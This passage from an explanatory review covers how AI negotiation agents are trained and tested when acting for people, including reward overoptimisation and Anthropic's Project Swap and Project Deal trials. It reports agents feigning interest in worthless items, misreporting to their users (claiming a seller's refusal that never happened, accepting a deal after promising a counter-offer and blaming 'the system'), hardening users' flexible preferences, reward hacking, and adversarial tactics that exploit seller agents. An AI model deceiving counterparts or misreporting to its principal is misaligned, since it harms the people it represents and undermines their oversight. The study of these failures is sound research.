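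The experiments also tested planning ahead during the conversation. Before each turn, the agent drafted ten possible messages, simulated five continuations of each, and sent the message with the best average result. The table gives average points, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

| Agent | Agent and partner, against the imitator | Agent and partner, against people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|
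| Imitation only | 5.4 and 5.5 | 4.7 and 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 and 4.2 | 4.3 and 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning ahead | 7.3 and 5.1 | 5.2 and 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 and 4.2 | 4.6 and 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against its practice partner but lowered it by 0.4 against people. Lewis and colleagues stress that the agent with both methods outscored its human partners, and when it closed a deal it averaged 8.0 points to their 7.1. But over 40% of its negotiations with people ended in an impasse. A principal cares about how many points the agent earns, and overall this agent earned no more than the imitator, which people had outscored by more than a point.

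The problem was the practice partner, which imitated people and served as a model of future counterparts. It rarely took zero points rather than give in to an opponent that would not move, though people often did. The training reward was correct, since it was exactly the score the principal would want.

The agents also learned tactics that nobody had asked for. They repeated the same demand in new words, which worked better on the imitator than on people. They opened messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, perhaps because such messages usually ended the human dialogues and so seemed likely to win acceptance. Some feigned interest in items that were worthless to them, to concede later. In one dialogue, an agent that valued only the two hats asked for everything except the ball, then conceded four books and got the full 10 points. A principal might dislike being represented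 this way, but the reward did not include honesty, which resembles the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

### A practice partner that gives in

Six years later, *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examined the practice partner more closely. About 80% of the human dialogues end in agreement, so a partner trained to imitate them has few refusals to learn from and tends to accept almost any deal. In one example, the partner accepts a deal worth 0 points to itself and 8 to the agent being trained, although a single hat would have given it 7.

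They tested two remedies in the same game. One was a "fair" training reward, which takes away three quarters of any gap between the two scores:

fair reward = own points − 0.75 × |own points − partner's points|

A split of 7 to 5 then earns the agent 5.5 and a split of 6 to 6 earns it 6, so it prefers the equal split. The other remedy was to change the agent's practice partner. Chawla and colleagues first trained one selfish and one fair agent against the imitator, then used these two as partners for new agents. If a conversation reached 20 messages, it counted as a walk-away and both sides scored zero. Each of the six resulting agents then bargained with about 100 people.

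| Training reward | Practice partner | Agent's points | Person's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Imitator | 5.58 | 4.70 | 20% |
| Own points | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24% |
| Own points | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 10% |
| Fair | Imitator | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5% |

The selfish agent that had practised with another selfish agent failed to reach a deal in about 10% of its conversations with people, half the rate of the standard selfish agent. Its human partners also earned more. Chawla and colleagues suggest that it had learned to give way because holding out against a stubborn practice partner left it with nothing.

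The agents' own points did not differ significantly, though a difference of half a point could easily go undetected in samples this small. The null result matters because the fair reward is deliberately wrong. It gives up some points for equality, although the principal's true utility is the points. Agents with the fair reward earned less in completed deals, 6.28 points against 6.79, but made up the loss by reaching deals more often. The overly generous reward thus roughly offset the overly compliant partner, much as a distorted reward partly offset a wrong counterpart model in Guy and colleagues' simulation. Relying on two errors to cancel would be risky, since either could change without the other.

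When two copies of the standard selfish agent met, they averaged 1.07 points each. They earned about 6.2 in the deals they completed, so they must have agreed in only about one conversation in six. Two copies of the agent that had practised with a selfish partner averaged 5.88. A developer who tested the standard agent only against the imitator would have missed this problem.

### Learning to hold out, then learning to close

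Bergemann and colleagues trained much larger models for a simpler task, haggling over the price of one item. Each side has a private reservation price and up to ten rounds. The agents send formal offers separately from their chat messages, so a program can score every deal without interpreting the chat. Some price would benefit both sides in about 65% of scenarios, and the right result in the rest is no deal.

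The experiments started with two versions of Qwen3, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which the models imitated selected negotiations that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had played against itself. The second stage was reinforcement learning against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which stayed fixed. The agent tried each scenario eight times, and the algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the average of the eight.

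The two stages had opposite effects. The table shows selected results against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, an OpenAI model that was not used in the agents' training. Deal rates and shares come from scenarios in which a good deal existed, while the figures for harmful deals come from the 400 scenarios per test in which no good deal was possible.

| Measure | Opponent | Original | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
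|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal rate, 14B seller | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| Deal rate, 14B seller | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
| Share of gains kept, 8B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Share of gains kept, 8B buyer | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| Harmful deals, 8B seller | GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Harmful deals, 8B seller | o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

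Imitation taught the agents to hold out for good terms. Their share of the gains rose by 15 to 40 percentage points in every test, including those against o3-mini, but deal rates mostly fell. The 8B buyer closed more deals, probably because the original model was too weak to bargain coherently. Reinforcement learning then taught the agents to close deals, and most measures returned to within 2 points of where they had started. The 14B seller almost never made a harmful deal at any stage, but the study included only two models, too few to show whether size protected it.

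Bergemann and colleagues blame the training reward, which had four parts, each between 0 and 1:

R = 0.5 × readable commands + 0.5 × working commands + 0.5 × consistency + share of gains

The last part is the agent's share of the available gains if it makes a deal within its own limit, and 0 if it walks away or accepts a price beyond that limit. The consistency part doesn't penalise going beyond the limit either. It only penalises an agent for accepting terms worse than an offer it turned down earlier, or for proposing terms worse than those the other side has already rejected. A seller can therefore sell below cost and receive the same reward as one that refused.

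In an example with invented numbers, an agent considers an offer that is equally likely to gain its principal 10 or lose it 10. The true expected value of accepting is 0. If the reward counts losses as zero, accepting scores (10 + 0) / 2 = 5 on average and walking away scores 0, so training favours accepting. An offer with a one-in-ten chance of gaining 10 and a nine-in-ten chance of losing 10 would still score 1 on average, although the principal would lose 8 on average.

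The Qwen3 agents had less reason to accept bad deals than the agent in the illustration, because their instructions contained their exact price limits. An agent that always compared the offer with its limit would have been indifferent between a bad deal and no deal. But most scenarios rewarded making a deal, and nothing corrected a small model that was just as ready to make one in the other scenarios.

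The diagnosis is plausible for the harmful deals but doesn't explain everything. Multiplying the deal rate by the share kept gives a rough measure of what the principal gets in an average scenario with possible gains. Against GPT-4.1, the 14B seller originally got about 38%. After imitation it got at most 34%, because it closed only half its deals and sellers at that stage kept between 51% and 68% of the gains, depending on the price of the item. After reinforcement learning it got about 40%. Holding out had therefore hurt this seller's principal, and reinforcement learning reversed the loss.

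For the 8B buyer, the same calculation gives 12% originally and 28% after imitation. After reinforcement learning it was at most 20%, even if the agent closed every deal. Reinforcement learning had made this agent worse at what the last part of the reward measures, and a reward that scores bad deals too highly can't explain that. Perhaps the agent focused on the other parts, since well-formed and consistent behaviour could earn 1.5 of the 2.5 available points. Or perhaps the training didn't work well. Bergemann and colleagues call it a pilot study, and they did not retrain the models with a different reward to find out.

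They propose three changes for future work. The first, an explicit penalty for deals beyond the reservation price, would distinguish a bad acceptance from a sensible walk-away. In the illustration, counting the loss in full brings the score for accepting back to 0. A much larger penalty would probably make the agent refuse good offers close to its limit. The other two changes are to teach the agent to respect its limit before teaching it to maximise its gains, and to train it against several opponents.

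### Feedback without retraining

A learned reward can guide an agent without changing its parameters. Oh and colleagues had their buyer's agent write down its reasoning, score the plan with the formula they had fitted to twenty people's choices, and use the score to reason again before replying. They call this utility-based feedback. It doesn't require training the agent, and a developer could replace a faulty formula in minutes.

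When only one product was for sale and the seller ran on Google's Gemini-1.5-pro, the feedback raised a GPT-4o buyer's average score from 1.12 to 1.61. A Gemini-1.5-pro buyer, which already bargained well, improved only from 1.71 to 1.76. Across the tests, GPT-4o's deal rate rose 19 percentage points.

These gains are hard to interpret because the researchers measured them with the same formula they had given the agent. An agent that knows the formula should score higher whether or not its principal is better off. Some of the improvement also comes from reaching more deals, since an impasse scores zero. GPT-4o's completed deals scored about 1.5 in an earlier test, so 19% more deals would alone add nearly 0.3 points.

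As a second check, Oh and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of dialogues and pick the one that was better for the buyer. In 70% to 83% of comparisons, it picked the agent with feedback over one that only alternated reasoning and acting. This check is more independent than the formula, but it still doesn't measure what a real buyer wanted.

The formula also shares a flaw with the Qwen3 reward. Oh and colleagues describe consumer surplus as running from 0 to 1, with 0 for an unfavourable outcome or an infeasible price. If the agent applies that floor, overpaying can't push this term below 0, and the agent still gets full credit for buying the right camera.

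### When more optimisation makes things worse

The training experiments above used simple rules to score agents. A reward model learned from people's choices adds the danger of overoptimisation, because an agent that searches hard for high-scoring behaviour will tend to find behaviour that the model overrates. Researchers have measured overoptimisation mainly in chatbots.

Measuring the effect of an imperfect reward with people would take a huge number of judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the labels. Then they optimised answers against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the large model's scores. Best-of-n sampling generates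 n answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest.

The true score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the model from its starting point. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same behaviour. If the original agent makes a certain demand 1% of the time and the trained agent always makes it, the divergence is ln 100, or 4.6. With d as the square root of the divergence, the true gain R follows these formulas:

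Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

α is how quickly the true score improves at first, and β is how strongly the proxy's errors drag it down. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25, which are invented values. Choosing the best of about 150 answers then gives the largest true gain, 1.0. The best of 22,000 gives only 0.75, and at about 24 million the gain has vanished.

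Random noise in the proxy can't produce such a fall. If a proxy equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, the true score rises by half as much as the proxy, however far the optimisation goes. Gao and colleagues conclude that their proxies must have had another kind of error. In negotiation, a wrong weight or a missing issue in the reward model would be such an error.

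Larger proxies and more data both raised the true score that optimisation could reach. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Training on four times as much new data helped a lot, but repeating the same data four times didn't help. The study by Oh and colleagues used far fewer judgments but fitted only three weights, so the same threshold may not apply to it.

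Overoptimization also occurs in some newer methods that train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using another model's judgments in place of the true reward. Correcting for a known bias towards long answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

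The newest work asks how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit that is roughly:

largest true gain = σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of true quality across answers. Comparisons can only reveal good answers among those they include, which number about pM for a given prompt. The best of N random draws from a bell curve lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average. If p is 0.01 and M is 10,000, log(pM) is 4.6, and setting K above 4.6 gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. Doubling M raises the best answer's margin above the average by only about 7%.

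In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, which used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true gain grew with √(log M) about as predicted, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted the results nearly as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. A large reward model supplied the labels, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected existing answers and did not train a policy.

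Neither set of experiments involved negotiation, and the numbers probably don't carry over. The theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others. The qualities of different deals are related, which is why a few dozen comparisons were enough to rank thousands of deals in Tsimpoukis and colleagues' energy market. However, an agent that proposes the top-rated deal out of thousands already selects heavily, even without reinforcement learning. If its reward model misses something important about a few deals, the agent may well propose one of them.

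### Four ways to limit the damage

The commonest safeguard subtracts a penalty from the reward as the agent moves away from its starting model:

training score = reward − penalty weight × KL divergence

With a weight of 0.05, the penalty for always making a demand the agent once made 1% of the time is 0.05 × 4.6 = 0.23, so the change is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by about that much. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the penalty worked like stopping the training early. It limited how far the agent moved from its starting behavior, but at any given distance the true score was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

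Bergemann and colleagues used such a penalty for negotiation, mainly to preserve the quality of the language. It discouraged the agents from moving away from the versions that had just learned to hold out, but reinforcement learning made the agents stop holding out anyway. Bergemann and colleagues didn't train any agents without the penalty, so its effect is unknown. A stronger penalty might have kept the buyers' better terms, but it would also have kept the 14B seller's habit of losing half its deals, because the penalty preserves the starting model's good and bad behavior alike. Lewis and colleagues regularly returned to human dialogues during training, which had a similar effect. It kept the agents intelligible but didn't stop them from being stubborn.

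An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately, for instance from different random starting points. Their scores tend to be similar for deals that are well covered by the training data, but often differ for deals that aren't. Suppose three models score the camera at $450 as 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3, and an instalment plan with an unusual cancellation clause as 1.2, 2.6 and 3.1. The plan has the higher average, 2.3 against 2.2, but an agent that goes by the lowest score buys the camera, because its lowest score is 2.1 and the plan's is 1.2.

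More generally, pessimistic scoring subtracts an amount for uncertainty. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average gives the camera 2.1 and the plan 1.5. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Coste, Eisenstein, Huang and their co-authors in which ensembles and pessimism reduced overoptimisation. According to the title of one of these papers, however, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Aouad and colleagues also cite Zhu and colleagues, who showed theoretically that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant options.

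This evidence is about training language models in general, and there are two reasons to expect pessimism to help less in negotiation. First, if none of the reward models has a term for the warranty, they will all score dropping it for a small discount as an improvement, and their agreement will look like confidence. Second, pessimism makes every uncertain deal look worse compared with walking away, which has a known value of zero. The buyer's agent in the theory section that understated its principal's value had the same bias, which helped only while sellers declared their true costs. Pessimism seems safer for choosing between offers than for deciding whether to sign.

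Varying the practice partner has the most direct support, since Chawla and colleagues tested it with people. Changing the selfish agent's partner from the imitator to another selfish agent halved the impasses. But they used only one fixed partner at a time. Training became unstable when they tried using a variety of partners to teach an agent whom to press and whom to accommodate. They suspect that the conversations were too short for the agent to tell what kind of partner it was facing.

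Training with varied partners corrects the agent's expectations of the other side, but it does not correct a wrong model of what its principal wants. An agent that has learned to ignore the warranty will keep ignoring it against every partner unless the training score includes the warranty's value. Varied partners also prepare the agent only for the kinds of behaviour the developer thought to include, so a counterpart that looks for weaknesses may find one that no practice partner ever exploited.

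## Language-model agents bargaining for real people

The agents in the training experiments received their principals' values as numbers, but someone who asks a language model to sell a bicycle gives it a few sentences, and the agent has to infer the rest of what they want. Most tests of language-model negotiators skip this step. Pan and colleagues note that in benchmarks such as PieArena, which ranks language models in realistic negotiation scenarios, each agent negotiates for itself. When a benchmark does include a user, the agent only reads a description of that user before the negotiation begins.

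A benchmark of this kind measures how well an agent bargains when it already has the right preferences, so it can rank agents in the wrong order for a principal who has to explain what they want. Suppose one agent secures 80% of the best attainable result when it knows its principal's preferences, but misunderstands one principal in three. Another secures 70% and misunderstands one in ten. The benchmark would put the first agent ahead by ten points. But if a misunderstood principal gets 25% from either agent, the first agent secures 62% on average and the second 66%.

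Two trials at Anthropic started from conversations with real people, so their agents could misunderstand whom they were representing.

### What a five-minute chat conveys

In Project Swap, which Anthropic published in September 2026, employees in six of the company's offices each brought in a book to give away. They chatted briefly with Claude, the company's language model, about what they like to read. A Claude agent then represented each employee on an open trading floor, where it pitched the book and negotiated trades with other people's agents. The goal was for everyone to go home with a summer book they would enjoy.

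The participants also ranked ten books according to their interests, and Anthropic scored the agents against these rankings. Ten books make 45 pairs. An agent that agrees with its person on 61% of them gets about 27 right and 18 wrong, while guessing would get 22 or 23 right. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it probably is, since five minutes is only enough time to mention a few favourites.

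A rough calculation gives an idea of what 61% is worth to the reader. Suppose a person's enjoyment of the books and the agent's estimate of it both follow bell curves. The share of pairs on which they agree then depends on the correlation between the two:

share of pairs in agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(correlation) / π

Agreement on 61% of pairs corresponds to a correlation of 0.34. If the agent could take whichever book it rated highest, its average gain over a random pick would be 34% of a perfectly informed agent's. Agreement on 67% of pairs would raise that share to half, and agreement on 77% would raise it to three quarters. A slightly longer interview could therefore help a lot if the extra questions raised agreement by even six points.

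The results from the trading floor are consistent with this. According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their participants. Poor bargaining and missing information can each block the same trade. Suppose Ana's agent holds a thriller and Ben's agent holds a history of Rome. Ana would get 8 points of enjoyment from the history and 3 from the thriller, while Ben would get 7 from the thriller and 4 from the history. Swapping would raise their total from 7 to 15. The swap fails if Ana's agent wrongly predicts that she prefers thrillers and declines it. It also fails if each agent has accurate information about its person's tastes but the two haggle until time runs out.

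Better bargaining would fix only the second failure. The first leaves Ana 5 points worse off and Ben 3 points worse off, even though Ben's agent did everything right, and nothing in the messages would look like a mistake.

Project Swap is the most direct evidence so far that an agent's poor knowledge of its principal, more than poor bargaining, can limit what real people get. However, the evidence is mainly about missing information rather than wrong information. An agent that has no information about Ana's view of history books might risk the swap, while one that has wrongly learned that she hates them never would. Trading may also have been easier than in other studies because a book swap has few terms to settle.

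Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. A stronger model might get better results by haggling better or by inferring more from the same chat. No model could infer a preference that nothing in the chat suggested.

These scores measure agreement with people's stated rankings, but people can be wrong about which unread books they would enjoy. If a person's ranking correctly predicts their enjoyment for 85% of pairs, and the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the person's, a perfect agent would score only 85%. An agent that scored 61% would actually be right about 66% of pairs. The scores can also be too high, for example when the person and the agent both rank a novel too high because it is famous. Asking participants again after they had read the books would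 help show whether the scores are too low or too high.

The participants also worked for an AI company, so they probably brief a language model better than most people. At worst, they would end up with a book they didn't want. If a house or a salary were at stake, people would presumably spend more than five minutes on the briefing, but they would also have many more preferences to convey.

### Worse prices that nobody noticed

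Anthropic's earlier trial, Project Deal, involved money and a much wider range of goods. Anthropic reports that in December 2025 Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco for under ten minutes each, asking what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Everyone had $100 to spend. The agents then traded on the company's Slack, and nobody could intervene or approve a deal once trading had begun. Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should work this way in the real world.

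Four copies of the market ran at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants honored the deals from only one of the all-Opus markets. Its agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants met to exchange the goods.

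| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 7 percentage points higher, not statistically significant |
| Fairness of deals, with 4 as the fair midpoint of a 7-point scale | 4.05 against 4.06 |

The median item sold for $12, so these price gaps are sizeable. Participants made 5.4 deals on average in the real market, so at about $2.50 a deal, being represented by Haiku instead of Opus would have cost a participant around $14. In one case the two models sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer, Opus for $65 and Haiku for $38.

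Participants could hardly tell the difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. After the trading ended, Anthropic showed them what their agents had bought and sold in each of the four markets and asked them to rank the four bundles. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus bundle and 11 their Haiku bundle. If each person had chosen by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

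Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off. That seems right about prices, which are hard to judge without seeing what a better agent would have got. But the participants may have cared more about which things they got than about a few dollars. Their rankings are Project Deal's closest measure of true utility, but 28 people are too few to detect a modest advantage from a stronger agent.

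Project Deal cannot isolate errors about preferences, because nobody recorded what participants would have thought of the deals their agents turned down. The price gaps aren't evidence of such errors, since the bike's owner surely preferred $65 to $38 and poor bargaining alone can explain the difference. For the other results, Haiku may have misread more of the interviews or haggled worse, and the data can't show which.

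The clearest preference error in the trial came from an Opus agent that bought one participant the exact snowboard he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had arrived by chance at such an accurate model of his preferences. The model did match his taste, but it didn't account for a second snowboard being worth little to someone who has the first. This is the same kind of mistake as valuing the machine without the storeroom. A ranking like the one in Project Swap might not have revealed it, because he might well have put this snowboard first if asked to rank ten by taste. A single question about what he already owned would have been enough, but it had to come during the interview because the agents could not consult anyone later.

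Instructions about bargaining style had little effect on sales or prices. One participant told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted to come across to colleagues as nice. Agents with aggressive instructions were not significantly more likely to sell, and they did not buy for less. They sold items for about $6 more, but their principals had asked for about $26 more in the interviews. Those higher asking prices accounted for almost all of the difference. The agents did follow at least some style instructions. When one participant asked for the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, his agent kept it up throughout.

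So misjudging how tough a principal wants to be may make little difference, but writing down the wrong asking price could lose them money. The evidence is weak, since sellers who asked for more may have had better things to sell, and a sample of 69 people can easily miss a small effect of negotiating style. The setting was also friendly, because Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive and the agents were trading on behalf of colleagues.

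### Opening prices and wrong weights

In Project Deal, a lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus asked $60 and several buyers bid it up, but for $35 when Haiku asked $40 and then came down. One ruby is weak evidence, but Cosentino and colleagues found that the final price depended on the first price in a similar way in simulated car purchases, where they knew both sides' utility functions.

The agents ran on Qwen3-235B, and a second round of experiments used DeepSeek-R1. Each condition had 100 negotiations with randomly drawn weights. An informed agent received a summary that sorted the other side's terms into critical, important and flexible. With neither side informed, the two sides' utilities added up to 1.096 on average, where each side's ideal contract counts as 1. With both informed, the total was 1.148, an increase of less than 5%. All of the increase went to the buyer, and the seller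 ended up worse off than when neither side was informed.

To find out why, the researchers had a language model extract each agent's beliefs about the other side from its written reasoning. They then calculated two numbers for every new offer:

concession = sum of the changes in the direction the agent believes the other side wants

own gain = average change, in the agent's own preferred direction, on its most important terms

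Suppose a buyer's agent believes the seller wants a higher price, so it raises its offer from $30,000 to $32,000. This is a concession of 0.08, measured as a share of the buyer's price range. If the agent asks for nothing in return, its own gain is negative. If it also asks for an extended warranty that the buyer values highly, both the concession and the gain can be positive, which makes the offer a trade. The agents moved towards what they thought the other side wanted, but they did not reliably gain something in return. When only one side had the information, that side often made the concessions with the least compensation.

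If opening prices shape the final deal more than utility weights do, an agent with a wrong weight might reach nearly the same deal as an agent with the right one. In the machine and storeroom example, a tiny error could ruin the deal once the modelled weight crossed a threshold, but only because both agents calculated the Nash bargaining solution exactly. That threshold would not affect agents that settle near the first terms offered.

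Such an agent resists errors only because it makes little use of correct information. Suppose it always splits both the hours and the space in half, which is worth 0.50 to the principal. An agent that follows the weights exactly gets its principal 0.70 when they are right and 0.25 when they are reversed. The exact agent therefore does better on average unless it has the weights reversed in more than 44% of negotiations.

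Errors that change the opening offer should matter more to an agent that follows opening prices. If the buyer's agent wrongly values the camera at $550 for its principal, it may open too high, and the rest of the talks will start from there. Consistent with this, opening offers that claimed more of the bargaining range went with higher payouts in Pan and colleagues' negotiations, with a median within-model correlation of 0.39. For current agents, a mistake about a price limit or target may therefore do more harm than a mistake about how a principal weighs the warranty against the delivery date.

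This is an inference, because Cosentino and colleagues never gave an agent the wrong weights. It might not hold for better models than the two they used, which both date from 2025. An agent that used its weights properly would gain more from correct ones and lose more from wrong ones.

Newer models also have trouble turning information into better deals. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) tested ten models in 30 simulated auction markets each and varied how much information the agents received. Full disclosure lowered the total gains from trade for every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash. GPT-6 Sol did better with more information when the gains available to the last worthwhile pair of traders were small or medium, but worse when they were large. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 lost the most in the markets where those gains were large.

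The losses came from well-matched buyers and sellers who failed to trade because the buyer bid less than the seller asked. If every matched pair had traded, they would have achieved more than 99% of the possible gains. For instance, a buyer who values a good at 100 and learns that the seller would accept 60 may bid 65. If the seller has learned about the buyer too and asks for 95, they lose a trade worth 40. This resembles the shading in Chatterjee and Samuelson's game. The sellers in the car purchase used what they knew to accommodate the buyer, whereas greed or overconfidence would better explain the failed auctions. A more accurate model of the counterpart can apparently make the deal worse in either way.

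### Correcting the agent during the talks

A principal who answers questions while the agent bargains could correct a mistake before it ends up in the contract. The theory of when to ask assumes that the agent accurately relays both the answers and the offers. Pan and colleagues tested language-model agents that could privately consult a user. The user was another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which knew its own payoffs exactly. It briefed the agent before the first offer and answered questions during the talks, and the final deal needed its approval.

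The researchers compared this user with two quieter ones and with no user at all, across seven games and eight models.

| User's part in the negotiation | Change in payout | Negotiations in which the agent misled or pressured its user |
|---|---|---|
| No user (exact preferences in the prompt) | baseline | not applicable |
| Gives only stock replies | −0.3% | 8.6% |
| Takes part before the talks, then gives stock replies | +7.0% | 8.8% |
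| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |

About half of the gain in payout came from the conversation before the talks. Keeping the user involved afterwards added another 6.7 points, but raised the share of negotiations with misconduct towards the user by 5.5 points. The agent made false or misleading statements to the counterpart in 2.6% of negotiations without a user and 5.5% of those where the user took part throughout.

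The averages combine very different results across tasks and models. Having a user raised payouts by 36% in a simple sale of one good, but by only 1% in the sale of a used car. Claude Sonnet 5 barely gained from having a user. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its user in half of its negotiations, compared with 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. For a principal choosing an agent, each model's rate seems to matter far more than the overall rate.

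Most of the misconduct was false reporting, which occurred in about 13% of negotiations. One agent urged its user to accept a deal, saying the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. Another told its user that it would make a counter-offer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". These false reports did not earn the agents more, so they look more like errors than a tactic. Longer conversations explain about a third of the increase in false or misleading statements to the counterpart.

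False reports could also damage the agent's model of its principal. Suppose the camera seller would take $450, but the agent tells the buyer that $490 is the seller's final price and asks whether to go ahead. The buyer says yes because $490 is below the $500 limit, but an agent that treats this answer as information about the buyer's preferences may conclude that the buyer doesn't mind paying more.

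In the example of the machine and the storeroom, asking the principal was worth 0.142 when the answers were always right. If false reports made 13% of the answers wrong, asking would be worth 0.094. If they made 46% wrong, matching Haiku's rate of false reporting, asking would be slightly worse than not asking. That is far too pessimistic as a forecast, since many false reports would not change the principal's answer.

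Requiring principals to approve the final deal protects them only partly. A buyer who reads "$450, no warranty" can object that the warranty is missing, even if the agent's reward model doesn't include warranties. But if the agent claims, without having asked, that the seller refuses to include one, the buyer will probably sign and never learn that a deal at $477.50 with the warranty was possible. A platform could show principals the actual offers next to the agent's account of them. This would let the buyer spot a misreported price, but wouldn't reveal possible deals that neither side had proposed.

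Agents also misrepresented their users to the other side by presenting flexible preferences as fixed conditions, which Pan and colleagues call preference hardening. This happened in 17.4% of negotiations with a user and 2.9% of those without one. In one case, the user described a goal as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and asked the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the counterpart that the target was non-negotiable.

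An agent can harden its principal's position even when its model of the principal is perfectly accurate, which leaves the counterpart with a false one. Suppose the camera buyer hopes to pay $450 but would go to $500, and the agent says $450 is final. A seller with a cost of $400 may accept. A seller with a cost of $460 will leave, even though any price between $460 and $500 would have suited both sides. Overall, hardening was barely associated with higher payouts for the agent, with a median correlation of only 0.08.

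OpenAI's models had the lowest rates of misleading their users, but another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified the misconduct, so the judging could be biased. DeepSeek's model also had a low rate, though, at 5.1%. Both sides of each negotiation ran on the same model, so false reports might be more or less common with a counterpart that behaves differently.

Approval would probably protect real people less than it protected the simulated user, which knew exactly what every deal was worth to it. The participants in Project Deal saw the results of all four markets side by side and still rated the weaker model's deals as equally fair.

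## Stress tests and early deployments

Most counterparts in the studies so far only bargained for good terms. An agent can lose far more from the same error when its counterpart is looking for mistakes to exploit.

Suppose the camera seller also stocks ten accessories. Each costs the seller $25, is worth $30 to the buyer and has a list price of $28. The buyer's agent values nine of them correctly but values the tenth at $80. If the seller keeps to its list prices, the error costs the buyer nothing, because the buyer pays $28 for the tenth accessory and gains $2, as with the others. But a seller that experiments with prices will discover that the agent would pay up to $80 for the tenth accessory and might charge $75 for it, in which case the buyer loses $45.

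The agent's average error over the ten accessories is only $5, so a test of its overall accuracy might miss the problem. In the training experiments, the agent found the mistakes in a reward model by searching for high scores. Here the counterpart searches for them, and a KL penalty during the agent's training does not limit how long the counterpart can search.

### Odd appeals

Huang, Payne and colleagues automated this kind of search in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, which Microsoft Research published in May 2026. In their tests, a seller's agent had ten coffee beans, each worth $4 to it. A buyer's agent had $30 and valued each bean at $8. The agents had five turns to agree, and any price between $4 and $8 per bean would benefit both.

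The researchers used a language model to turn 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many of them unrelated to trade, into about 30,000 bargaining tactics. A buyer's agent running on GPT-5 then tried these on the seller. Many tactics relied on made-up rules and emergencies, or supposed technical obstacles to paying more, and a human seller would probably not have taken them seriously.

GPT-5 bargained against itself 1,000 times without any special tactics, and neither side ever made a loss. With the tactics, GPT-5 sellers made a loss in 0.5% of negotiations, compared with 0.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.1% for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The tactics almost certainly had an effect, because if GPT-5's loss rate had been 0.5% without them, the chance of 1,000 negotiations without a loss would have been less than 1%.

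The seller agents handled familiar bargaining tactics well. When buyers opened with extreme offers, made calculated concessions or appealed to authority, the sellers held their price, made counter-offers or named the tactic in their reasoning. Huang and colleagues give no loss rates for these tactics, so it's unclear how much more effective the unusual ones were.

A loss rate of 0.5% is more worrying if the buyer can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, a buyer would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 92% chance in 500. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, but a buyer who found a tactic that worked could use it again on other copies of the same agent.

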